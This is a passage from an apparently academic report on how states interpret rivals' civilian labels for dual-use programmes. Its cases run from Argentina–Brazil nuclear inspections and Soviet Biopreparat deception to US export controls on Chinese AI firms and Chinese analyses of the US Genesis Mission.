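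Historians disagree about how much the two countries feared each other. Some think each was developing nuclear technology as insurance against the other. Others, whom Spektor's evidence tends to support, think neither was ever frightened enough to create a real security dilemma. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* gives the presidents more credit and says they "took a leap of faith" after crises over the dam, Pilcaniyeu and Cachimbo. The former officials preferred to remember the process as smooth, but Mallea and colleagues found that the documents contradicted them. Brazil in particular moved slowly, and its foreign ministry had immediately dismissed Findley's proposal.

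The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) uses inspectors from each country to check nuclear sites in the other. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC also signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes ABACC as the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency and says the two neighbours had been "rivals rather than mortal enemies".

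ABACC was created too late to explain why the rivalry eased, but it has since helped to limit suspicion. After 2003, Brazil revived its enrichment programme and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, and a few senior Brazilians spoke in favour of acquiring nuclear weapons or the knowledge to build them, which worried Argentine officials. According to a 2009 American embassy cable that Spektor cites, they said that if Brazil left ABACC or moved towards a weapon, Argentina would demonstrate its own nuclear abilities with a peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Some Argentines have also opposed signing a stricter agreement with the IAEA because it might make ABACC redundant, and they would then lose their only means of monitoring the Brazilian programme.

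When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant in 2004, it let international inspectors in but would not let them see the centrifuges, saying the inspectors might steal industrial secrets. The trade-off between monitoring and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe therefore applied even to a country that had already accepted inspectors.

### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make. The army destroyed its stockpile in the early 1970s. Its main production plant, at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, became a civilian centre for toxicology research, and part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, where the weapons programme had been centred, became a cancer research laboratory.

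The United States gave up weapons, staff and production capacity in these steps, so they were more informative than a new name would have been. But Soviet observers had reasons for doubt. The army kept a laboratory at Fort Detrick for defensive research, which involves many of the same germs as weapons research. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that CIA staff had kept a small store of shellfish toxin against Nixon's orders. No foreign inspectors could check the conversions, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which both countries signed, did not provide for inspections.

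The best-known evidence of Soviet disbelief comes from Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who emigrated to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were merely hiding their programme better. He joined the programme in 1975, so he can report what its staff believed but not why Soviet leaders had expanded it.

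American intelligence may have strengthened this disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to persuade Moscow that a secret American biological weapons programme still existed. If he is right, one part of the American government was undermining a true statement by another. The Soviet expansion has other possible explanations. Leading Soviet biologists wanted money for modern genetics and told their government that it had military uses. Soviet leaders might also have believed Nixon and seen a chance to get ahead.

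### Biopreparat and the site visits

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union created a network of institutes and factories called Biopreparat. It was officially part of the civilian microbiology industry and did make vaccines and medicines, but it also developed biological weapons for the Ministry of Defence. The civilian work made the cover convincing, because a foreign visitor who saw a laboratory studying plague vaccines would have been seeing real research.

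Western governments suspected a Soviet weapons programme long before they understood Biopreparat. In April 1979 at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible, and in 1994 a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. Biopreparat remained largely unknown until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it.

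The defection led to the first visits. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes. Their hosts stuck to the civilian explanation and refused to let them take samples, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. That December a Soviet delegation that included Alibek toured American sites, among them Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff. What he saw finally convinced him that the American weapons programme had ended. He wrote that his superiors nevertheless wanted a report saying that it continued.

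Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in 1992, and that September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's non-military biological sites, with military ones to follow. Western teams visiting Russian civilian plants found equipment that seemed to have been designed for weapons. Russian teams insisted on visiting private companies in return, and alleged that a drug company's plant in Indiana could still produce germs, the purpose for which the US Army had built it in the Second World War. The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the visits to non-military sites stopped in the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US State Department has judged in its annual arms control reports that Russia still has an offensive programme.

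### How deception affects later labels

Signalling theory suggests how one false civilian label could make later true ones less believable. Suppose observers think that 60 per cent of governments seeking weapons use a civilian label. The label then raises their belief that a programme is peaceful from 0.5 to about 0.63. If a scandal convinces them that the share is 90 per cent, as in the earlier worked example, the label raises that belief only to 0.53. An honest government therefore loses most of the benefit of its label because of what another government did.

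Something like this happened after 1974, when exporters began asking other buyers of civilian nuclear technology for firmer guarantees. India's peaceful label was not purely deceptive, since India had no immediate plans for an arsenal. The label lost credibility because it described India's intentions, while Pakistan was worried about India's capabilities. The biological case is clearer. After Biopreparat, Western experts had good reason to treat a Russian vaccine plant as a possible weapons plant, and Russia would have found it hard to prove otherwise, even at sites that had changed their work.

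People involved in deception also seem to expect it from their rivals. Alibek's colleagues worked inside a false civilian organisation and assumed that the Americans had one too, much as Korolev's circle had expected the Americans to hide their satellite. A government that disguises its own weapons work as civilian may therefore be especially hard to convince that a rival's civilian programme is genuine.

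Access to facilities changed more minds than declarations did, but only under some conditions. Argentina and Brazil had each called their programmes peaceful for years, and visits and inspections gave them something they could check. Alibek changed his mind at Fort Detrick after more than 15 years of disbelief, but his superiors did not want to hear his conclusion. The visits to Biopreparat made the Western experts more suspicious because their hosts were hiding something. Nuclear programmes were also easier to verify than biological ones, because inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, whereas a biologist can destroy a culture before a visit and grow it again afterwards.

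These three cases were chosen because they are well known, so they cannot show how often any of this happens. Historians know most about deceptions that failed, so the cases leave out successful ones, as well as the many civilian programmes that no rival questioned. The cases also cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of good relations. Argentina and Brazil had settled their main dispute and were not very afraid of each other before they opened their plants, while India and Pakistan, which had fought a war less than three years before the test, had no inspections. A better test would be a pair of frightened rivals who gave each other full access. The closest example here is the exchange between Russia and the West in the 1990s, which ended before Western experts had seen inside Russia's military laboratories.

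## How Washington reads Chinese civilian AI

China has an official policy, called military-civil fusion, of making its civilian and defence industries serve each other. American officials therefore doubt claims that Chinese AI is civilian for a different reason than Western inspectors doubted such claims about Soviet vaccine plants. They think a Chinese AI company with no military customers may still belong to a system that could later turn its products to military use.

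### The fusion policy

Chinese leaders began trying to link the civilian and defence industries in the 1950s. In the 1980s and 1990s this mostly meant arms factories switching to consumer goods. By the end of the 1990s civilian products made up more than 80 per cent of the defence sector's output, according to Kot. But the army now wanted better electronics, partly because it had studied the American victory in the Gulf War of 1991. Commercial companies were overtaking the arms industry in making them. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, called for "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping's government made it a national strategy in 2016 and set up a central commission to run it in January 2017.

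Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, defence companies sell civilian goods and civilian companies supply the armed forces. Private firms gained formal permission to compete for defence contracts in 2005, and the army opened a website for its purchase notices in 2015. China's 2017 national AI plan made fusion one of its core missions and called for technology to move both ways between the civilian and military sectors.

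This complicates export controls, which often rely on a buyer's promise to use a product for civilian purposes. Kot notes that civilian companies often have better access to foreign technology than Chinese arms makers. If they buy a chip abroad and supply it to the army, the army gets around the exporting country's restrictions and conceals what it is working on.

A company might also make the promise sincerely but be unable to keep it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and companies have few legal ways to refuse. State bodies have also bought stakes of about 1 per cent, known as golden shares, in subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. At ByteDance's main Chinese company, the stake let the internet regulator appoint a board member who can reportedly veto decisions about content. As secretary of state, Antony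 Blinken said that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state".

### How far fusion works in practice

Official Chinese figures suggest a much looser system. In 2016, fewer than 3.5 per cent of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development or production.

The Chinese military's purchases look more like what American officials fear. Researchers at CSET studied 343 AI contracts that the military published in 2020 and identified 273 suppliers. About 61 per cent were private technology companies, a much larger share than state-owned firms. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a small share of a very large private sector can still make up most of the military's AI suppliers. Most of the suppliers were small specialists, and two thirds were founded since 2010, so the best-known Chinese AI companies are not typical of them.

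Some scholars think outsiders exaggerate the state's reach. They argue that the Communist Party's growing presence in private companies has been mostly rhetorical and has not changed how the companies operate. Kot adds that the American worry may come partly from the United States seeing itself as a free-market country facing an authoritarian opposite. Kot also considers the long-term success of military-civil fusion uncertain.

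American officials have also made the opposite mistake of overestimating how independent Chinese companies are. In 1998 Premier Zhu Rongji tried to explain to the former president George H.W. Bush that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not privatising them. Bush reportedly replied that, whatever Zhu called it, "we know what's going on". Many Westerners at the time made the same mistake and expected China to become a liberal market economy. Xi's reforms surprised them, which may have strengthened the later distrust.

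By 2026 the more alarmed view was common in Washington. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, wrote that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would first have to pass a law. The 3.5 per cent figure is some evidence against this, but it is ten years old and a poor guide to what the companies would do in a war. In an analysis cited by the same article, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, says DeepSeek's AI has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernise its medical services. This is a military use, but it resembles how American hospitals use ChatGPT.

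### From individual buyers to a whole country

Kot's thesis is the most detailed attempt here to show that these suspicions changed American policy. He tests his theory about companies' ties to the state and the armed forces with process tracing, which means following a series of decisions to see whether the supposed cause appears at each step. He uses the strictness of American export controls as his measure of how threatening Washington found Chinese technology:

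| Period | How American officials saw Chinese industry | American controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | All of it served the state and its army | Near-total embargo |
| 1980s | The question hardly mattered, because China was a partner against the Soviet Union | Looser, and even some arms sales |
| 1990s to 2018 | They could usually tell civilian buyers from military ones | Easy terms for civilian buyers, strict ones for military buyers |
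| 2019 to 2022 | More and more civilian companies seemed to help the army | Rapid growth in the number of restricted companies |
| From October 2022 | They could no longer separate the two reliably | Country-wide limits on advanced chips |

The export rules for fast computers show how the system worked when officials trusted the civilian-military distinction. From 1996, civilian buyers in China could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (a measure of computing speed) without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. In 2007 the Commerce Department confirmed that its general policy was to approve sales for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. As late as 2020, by one estimate, $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technology subject to controls, and about 98 per cent of that amount was shipped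 without a licence.

The United States stops individual buyers mainly through the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of organisations to which American companies may not freely send certain goods. Kot collected the listings with a program and used a language model to sort the government's stated reasons. In May 2019, just before the United States added the telecoms company Huawei, 132 Chinese entities were on the list for supporting military uses in China. By March 2025 there were 712, and these additions made up about two thirds of all new Chinese listings. In April 2025 China had 1,065 entities on the list in all, almost as many as Russia, which was at war. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185.

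American officials evidently did not need the slogan "military-civil fusion" to restrict a company. The stated reasons for only 175 of the Chinese listings mention it, while those for at least 471 mention "military modernization". The slogan had existed since 2007, when Washington reaffirmed its lenient treatment of civilian buyers, so it did not cause alarm by itself.

Listing companies one at a time works poorly if the government thinks any company might pass goods to the army. The controls of 7 October 2022 therefore applied to China as a whole. They covered ordinary commercial chips as well as the chips designed or modified for military use that earlier rules had covered, so a buyer gained almost nothing by proving that it was civilian. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, export control specialists whom Kot quotes, concluded that Washington now regarded China's ability to make advanced chips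 as a security risk in itself, whoever used them.

### Is hostility a simpler explanation?

The United States might have tightened its controls simply because it saw China as an enemy. Officials who fear a country will want to restrict its technology, and will also tend to believe that its companies are arms of the state. In that case, the belief would accompany the controls without causing them. Kot raises this objection but does not test it. A proper test would compare two equally hostile periods, one in which American officials could more easily tell civilian from military buyers than in the other, and he warns that no such pair may exist.

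The 1990s come closest to separating Kot's theory from an explanation based on hostility. Relations worsened after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, yet Washington loosened controls on dual-use exports, so hostility can't be the whole explanation. The loosening fits Kot's theory, because China's companies seemed to be growing more independent at the time. But it doesn't show that the theory is right, because American firms were also eager to sell, and European companies would have sold to China if American firms had not.

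Other evidence points to general rivalry. Western countries have had disputes with China over electric cars, which have little military use. The Huawei listing, which began the rapid growth after 2019, was officially based mainly on violations of American sanctions against Iran. Kot thinks Washington also wanted leverage in trade talks.

He also infers the level of fear from the strictness of the controls, so he cannot separately show that fear rose first and the controls followed. He acknowledges that his single case covers only the American side. His evidence makes it likely that American officials used fusion to justify wider controls, but it is unknown how much milder the controls would have been without it.

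### Lists and chips in 2026

The Pentagon keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. When Kot compared the main American lists in 2025, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business were on none of them. The Pentagon added Baidu and Alibaba to its list on 8 June 2026. Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, counts 188 companies on the new list, including the car makers BYD and Nio and the robot maker Unitree. Tencent was already listed, so the Pentagon had now named three of China's leading AI companies, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) points out.

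The listing has less practical effect than its name suggests. It is not a formal sanction, although it has barred the companies from Pentagon contracts since 30 June. According to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026), Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened to sue. The Pentagon removed the phone maker Xiaomi from a similar list after the company sued. Some analysts suspect that officials gave way because they did not want to reveal secret intelligence in court. If so, a company's removal from a list, like its presence there, is weak evidence of whether it has military ties.

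By the middle of 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, The Cipher Brief reports. Yet in the same year another part of the American government called Alibaba a military company. No chips had arrived by mid-2026, because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese suppliers.

American confidence is a more plausible reason for this partial easing than trust in China's civilian labels, since official distrust was increasing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' talks on AI in May were possible "because we are in the lead". He was not speaking about chip sales, but his remark fits the argument that a state is less afraid of a rival's technology when it thinks it can withstand a mistake.

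### Changing the name

From the late 2010s, Chinese officials began to replace the term "military-civil fusion" with "integrated national strategic system". Kot does not say that foreign criticism prompted the change. He describes the new phrase as more ambitious because it covers security institutions as well as industry and the armed forces. The body in charge is still called the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission.

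"Made in China 2025", a 2015 plan to build up ten high-tech industries, including AI and robotics, also became less prominent. Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature in March 2019, after American officials had repeatedly attacked it over the previous year.

The United States did not ease its policy in response to either change. It put Huawei on the Entity List two months after Li's speech. In October 2023, several years after Chinese officials began moving away from the word "fusion", the Commerce Department still cited the fusion strategy in its update to the chip controls. It had little reason not to, since the new name did not commit China to anything and covered work that was at least as broad. The new wording may even have hurt China's case, because a rival that sees the name change but not the policy can take it as concealment.

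Civilian labels were more successful when Chinese defence organisations used them with foreign companies. The Chinese government has reorganised many arms producers as corporations. One of these, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), found partners and suppliers including IBM, HP, Cisco and Oracle. In 2005 one of its institutes set up a joint venture with the American defence contractor Harris that reportedly made military-grade communications equipment for Chinese and Russian customers. CETC attracted foreign firms partly because it behaved like a commercial business and offered them access to the Chinese market. American sanctions ended most of this business in 2020. The foreign companies had wanted to believe the civilian label, and its success with them gave American officials a concrete reason to distrust later Chinese companies that looked commercial.

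### The Chinese objection

China can answer the American complaint by pointing out that the United States also relies on commercial companies for its defence, as the Pentagon's use of ChatGPT and Gemini shows. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military whom Kot quotes, found that Chinese planners based much of their fusion policy on a close study of the American defence industry. If China applied the standard that Washington applies to Alibaba, it would list many American technology companies as military companies.

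American officials could answer that their companies are free to refuse. Anthropic refused when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A Chinese company would find it much harder to sue its government over military work. But a foreign observer may notice the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic more than its right to refuse.

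### A proposal to prepare for strikes

The 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such intervention would be far more dangerous than export controls, which cut a civilian company off from its suppliers. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security under President Obama and is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The proposal is his own and is not American policy.

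The possible interventions include attacks on data centres. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes passages on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and one noting that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. His other recommendations include diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

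Civilian ownership would give a data centre little protection under this proposal. The reason to intervene is that China is about to gain a capability, which holds whether a company, a university or the army runs the computers. This is the logic of preventive war in the arms-race models.

But the report also gives reasons to doubt that a strike would make sense. CNAS finds that AGI is not yet the main goal of China's AI community and may never be. It argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. It also warns that the arrival of AGI may not be sudden or observable. An attacker would then have to guess both whether a data centre was close to producing AGI and what China would do with it.

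The Chinese-language article *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (华侨网, 2026) made a similar point, objecting that Stokes was using a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, although it accepted that a think tank's report is not a government decision. It also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who said it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future.

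Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, responded that China would answer such an attack by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*. Hu does not speak for the government, but fear of retaliation probably protects Chinese data centres better than their civilian status does.

Civilian data centres have already come under attack in a war. The Intercept (2026) reports that in March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that served customers across the Middle East. An article from Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit an Iranian state bank's data centre.

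The legal analysis site Just Security concludes that the law of armed conflict governed the Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres. Under that law, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre's protection therefore depends on what its computers are doing, which an enemy usually cannot see. But the attackers in these cases were already at war, and a government at peace would have much more to lose from a wrong guess.

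## How Beijing reads American AI programmes

Chinese analysts have reasons to doubt that American science can stay civilian, just as American officials doubt that a Chinese AI company can. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to launch the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI to speed up research. The department pays for much of American physics and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), designs and produces the country's nuclear weapons.

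### What the order contains

In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the department to link its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in an "American Science and Security Platform". Researchers would use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges for the programme to work on, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

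Most parts of the framing point both ways:

| Part of the framing | Civilian features | Military features |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Faster discovery in fields such as biotechnology, fusion energy and microchips | To "strengthen national security" and win a "race for global technology dominance" |
| Name and comparisons | "Genesis Mission" | The Manhattan Project, and the word "Security" in the platform's name |
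| Agency | The Department of Energy, with the president's science adviser providing general leadership | The same department makes nuclear weapons, and "national security sites" take part |
| Budget | No mention of defence money | No separate civilian budget line either |
| Secrecy | Student fellowships, a yearly report that covers publications, and some international collaboration | Classification rules, export controls and strict vetting of users |

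Trump did not mention weapons, the Pentagon or China in the order. His comparison with the Manhattan Project was partly about institutional history, since he recalled that the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of the project, but he also recalled that the project helped to win a war.

A White House press release issued the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), instead described the programme as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" and named three civilian science agencies as partners. The Manhattan Project comparison has spread more widely. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, for example, uses only that comparison in its opening summary, which describes a national mobilisation to restore America's technological lead over China.

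Genesis is much less military than the AGI programme that the congressional commission proposed a year earlier. The commission wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. Trump's Genesis order has no AGI goal and gives the Pentagon no special role. Genesis also differs from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which has an openly military purpose.

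The difference from the commission's plan has since narrowed, at least in wording. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (October 2026), the Department of Energy announced new grants to advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The grants were for research projects and were not a bid for superintelligence, but a Chinese official who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have reason to notice the phrase.

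### Weapons work inside a science programme

The military side of Genesis became clearer in February 2026, when the Department of Energy announced the first 26 challenges. In the department's release, Brandon Williams, its under secretary for nuclear security, said AI would help with tasks "from modernizing our nuclear deterrent to safeguarding critical infrastructure".

Seven of the Genesis Mission's challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material to its source, while others would speed up the transfer of new warhead designs to factories. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Lawrence Livermore researcher, told the magazine that much of the remaining science was dual-use. A particle accelerator, for instance, can also show how particles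 behave inside a weapon.

The first working result came from the weapons agency, NNSA, which in June 2026 announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and made with 3D printers (NNSA, 2026). They had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah. NNSA called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said that it had cost a fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and taken a seventh of the time. It described the vehicle as a proof of concept and did not say what kind of system might follow.

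In July the list grew to 33 challenges. FedScoop reported that the additions included the design of weapons components. The White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, with over 15 agencies taking part (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Its release opened with chronic disease and childhood cancer, but also quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, as saying that the Pentagon's investments would "support the American warfighter".

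The government gave the weapons challenge two different labels. The White House listed it under "Building American Industrial Strength", alongside microchips and industrial biology. The Department of Energy put it under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats" in the full list, *Genesis Mission*. The department explains there that AI should cut the development of conventional and nuclear weapons from years to months, because adversaries intend to speed up their own.

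Nine of the 33 challenges are in that security group, and three of the nine concern designing or producing weapons. The others include detecting biological attacks, checking software for hidden flaws and operating in space. The boundaries are loose, however, as the Pentagon also has a part in a challenge outside the group, on new uses for existing drugs.

Publishing such a list could reassure a rival that had feared worse. In the earlier Richardson example, each side settled at 4 units of arms if both counted half of the other's civilian AI as military. If both counted only 27 per cent, each would settle at about 3.1. But a list of challenges is a poor measure of military use, because one weapons project may take more computing time than ten medical ones.

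The research grants look more civilian than the list. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects the department chose in July, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead 19. The grants do not include Aires Tide, which the weapons laboratories had already flown.

Chinese analysts can read about American work on AI weapons in press releases, where officials promote it to a domestic audience, whereas Soviet analysts had to infer a military purpose for the Space Shuttle from its payloads and how far it could glide. It is unclear how much importance Chinese readers attach to the AI weapons work.

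### How Chinese writers describe Genesis

*America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), an early Chinese reading of the order, appeared two weeks after it, on 10 December 2025. Li Yan directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security. Li attributed the order's urgency to competition with China, although Trump had named no country. In Li's view, Washington had found that restricting chips was not enough and wanted AI-driven science to secure its lead.

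Li rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project, which was secret, took place in wartime and had one engineering goal. AI advances through many small improvements that spread across borders, so Li considered calling Genesis a new Manhattan Project "little more than a political rallying point". Li expected the programme to suffer from cuts to research funding, electricity shortages and difficulty getting agencies and companies to share data.

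So Li discounted the most military part of the framing and still saw a rival's bid for dominance. Li also said that Trump's order contained an admission that American science was lagging behind China's, which it does not. Like the mistranslated report on the Shuttle, this mistake supports what the reader already believed.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took the comparisons more seriously. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) described Genesis as a nationwide mobilisation on the scale of both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. They thought it would turn scattered government data into a "strategic force" for basic research. In their English summary, they use both comparisons to convey size and urgency, and do not distinguish the civilian project from the military one.

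Lu Chuanying (2026), of Tongji University, sees Genesis as part of a larger American plan. In an essay in a Tsinghua University collection on AI in China and the United States, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, Lu argues that the United States is following a "model-centred road" to AGI, in which a few large companies push the best models as far as they can. Genesis then applies those models to energy, materials, climate and the life sciences. China, by contrast, spreads AI through industry and public services, and its strategy documents do not mention AGI as a goal.

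Lu's account makes Genesis look more civilian than it is, because Lu includes climate, which is not one of the order's priority fields, and leaves out weapons. But it also makes American policy look more deliberate than it was. Lu traces systematic planning for AGI to a 2016 White House report, even though that report described general AI as at least decades away. Jervis warned of this tendency to see a single plan in a rival's separate decisions.

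In August, the business site Huxiu republished *美国正式启动创世纪计划*, an article by the commentary account 心智观察所 (2026), bringing it to a wider audience. The subtitle calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age, but the text is almost entirely about science, including an AI-designed power reactor, new battery materials and the evolution of the universe. It describes the weapons laboratories Lawrence Livermore and Sandia as research infrastructure. It concludes that the United States is moving the AI contest from chatbots into basic science.

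Neither Lu nor 心智观察所 discussed the weapons challenges, although the department had published them months earlier. In all four readings, the writers accept that Genesis is mainly about science but still treat it as a strategic move. Americans reacted similarly to Japan's Fifth Generation project, believing the civilian label and competing anyway. The sample is small, however, and none of these writers speaks for the government. Analysts in the Chinese armed forces may well have paid more attention to Aires Tide.

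### Alarm at civilian products

Chinese military writers have taken a close interest in American civilian AI for at least a decade. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, all those in China's largest academic database with the words for both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Researchers read all of them, more than 800,000 characters in total, and used software to count words. Most of the articles' authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

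Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and it came up more often than all other countries combined. The writers measured China's progress against it and treated it as a model to copy. They mostly thought China was behind and wrote about catching up rather than overtaking, contrary to the common view in Washington at the time.

Interest was slight until 2015 and then grew quickly. The study connects this growth with two American events with very different labels. One was the Pentagon's announcement in late 2014 of the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. The other was the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over a champion at the board game Go.

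AlphaGo had no military purpose, but the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how it worked and what it might do for military command. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, warned in another that a country that fell behind in this technology might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time.

A civilian label evidently did not stop military readers from seeing military uses, but the study cannot show how much the label mattered. It included only articles with "military" in the title, so it would have missed any Chinese writer who saw AlphaGo as only a game-playing program. The two events were close together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the growing interest, and China's own AI plan of 2017 gave people another reason to write on the subject. The articles are public and don't represent the army's official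 position.

The articles also contain some dissent. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on an exaggerated picture of AI could cause confusion and damage the army's modernisation. Few of the other writers shared their caution, which is unsurprising given that the articles are by people who work on military AI.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials worry about ideology and regime security as well as about losing the technological competition. A chatbot that answers political questions can threaten a government that controls political information, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. China responded by regulating generative AI and advancing its own. DeepSeek's success then caused alarm in the United States.

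In Zeng's account, ChatGPT made the Chinese government feel less secure, and DeepSeek then did the same to the American government. Both products came from private companies, and neither company had presented its product as a weapon. This sequence fits a security dilemma, but also ordinary commercial competition, in which DeepSeek would have built better models regardless of how officials felt about ChatGPT. Zeng's argument is more persuasive on regulation, since a government that saw ChatGPT only as a commercial rival would have had less reason to control what chatbots say.

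### Commercial models in the armed forces

The Pentagon's use of commercial AI gives Chinese writers a reason to distrust the civilian label on the whole industry. In an early case, Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone video under Project Maven until its staff protested in 2018.

In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024) listed the merging of military and civilian industry and technology among the ways the United States is rebuilding its strategy around AI. They called this *ronghe* ("fusion"), the word China uses for its own military-civil fusion policy. They expected the American changes to push other countries into similar ones, and advised China to watch closely and prepare. The Pentagon later put Gemini and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which would have confirmed their view.

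In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) focus on weapons and warn that American military AI may start an arms race and make each side's forces harder to observe. They recommend that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI, work for international rules, and look for common interests with the United States. These recommendations respond to American military use of AI and do not depend on what American companies call their products.

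Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to help train military AI. A company's civilian label is therefore a poor guide to who will use its model, since the users may include a rival's army.

The most specific Chinese fears concern nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Chinese researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles. China has about 620 warheads and relies on enough of them surviving a first attack. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could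 cut the time American nuclear decisions take from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

These studies are better evidence of military thinking than the commentaries on Genesis, because some come from the army's leading academy. But a journalist chose them without a fixed search rule like the one in the 140-article study, so it is unclear how typical they are. Military researchers also have a professional interest in finding threats. China was already protecting its missiles in other ways, such as spreading them out and building about 320 silos, so AI is only one of several possible reasons its arsenal has grown.

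These researchers fear a capability that civilian research could contribute to. One Genesis challenge would combine satellite images, sensor readings and intelligence to spot signs of secret nuclear weapons programmes in near real time. The Department of Energy presents this as a way to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but a Chinese missile officer might wonder whether similar software could find a mobile launcher. The department notes that growing demand for nuclear power will make civilian and military nuclear activity harder to tell apart.

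### Would an American AGI project provoke China?

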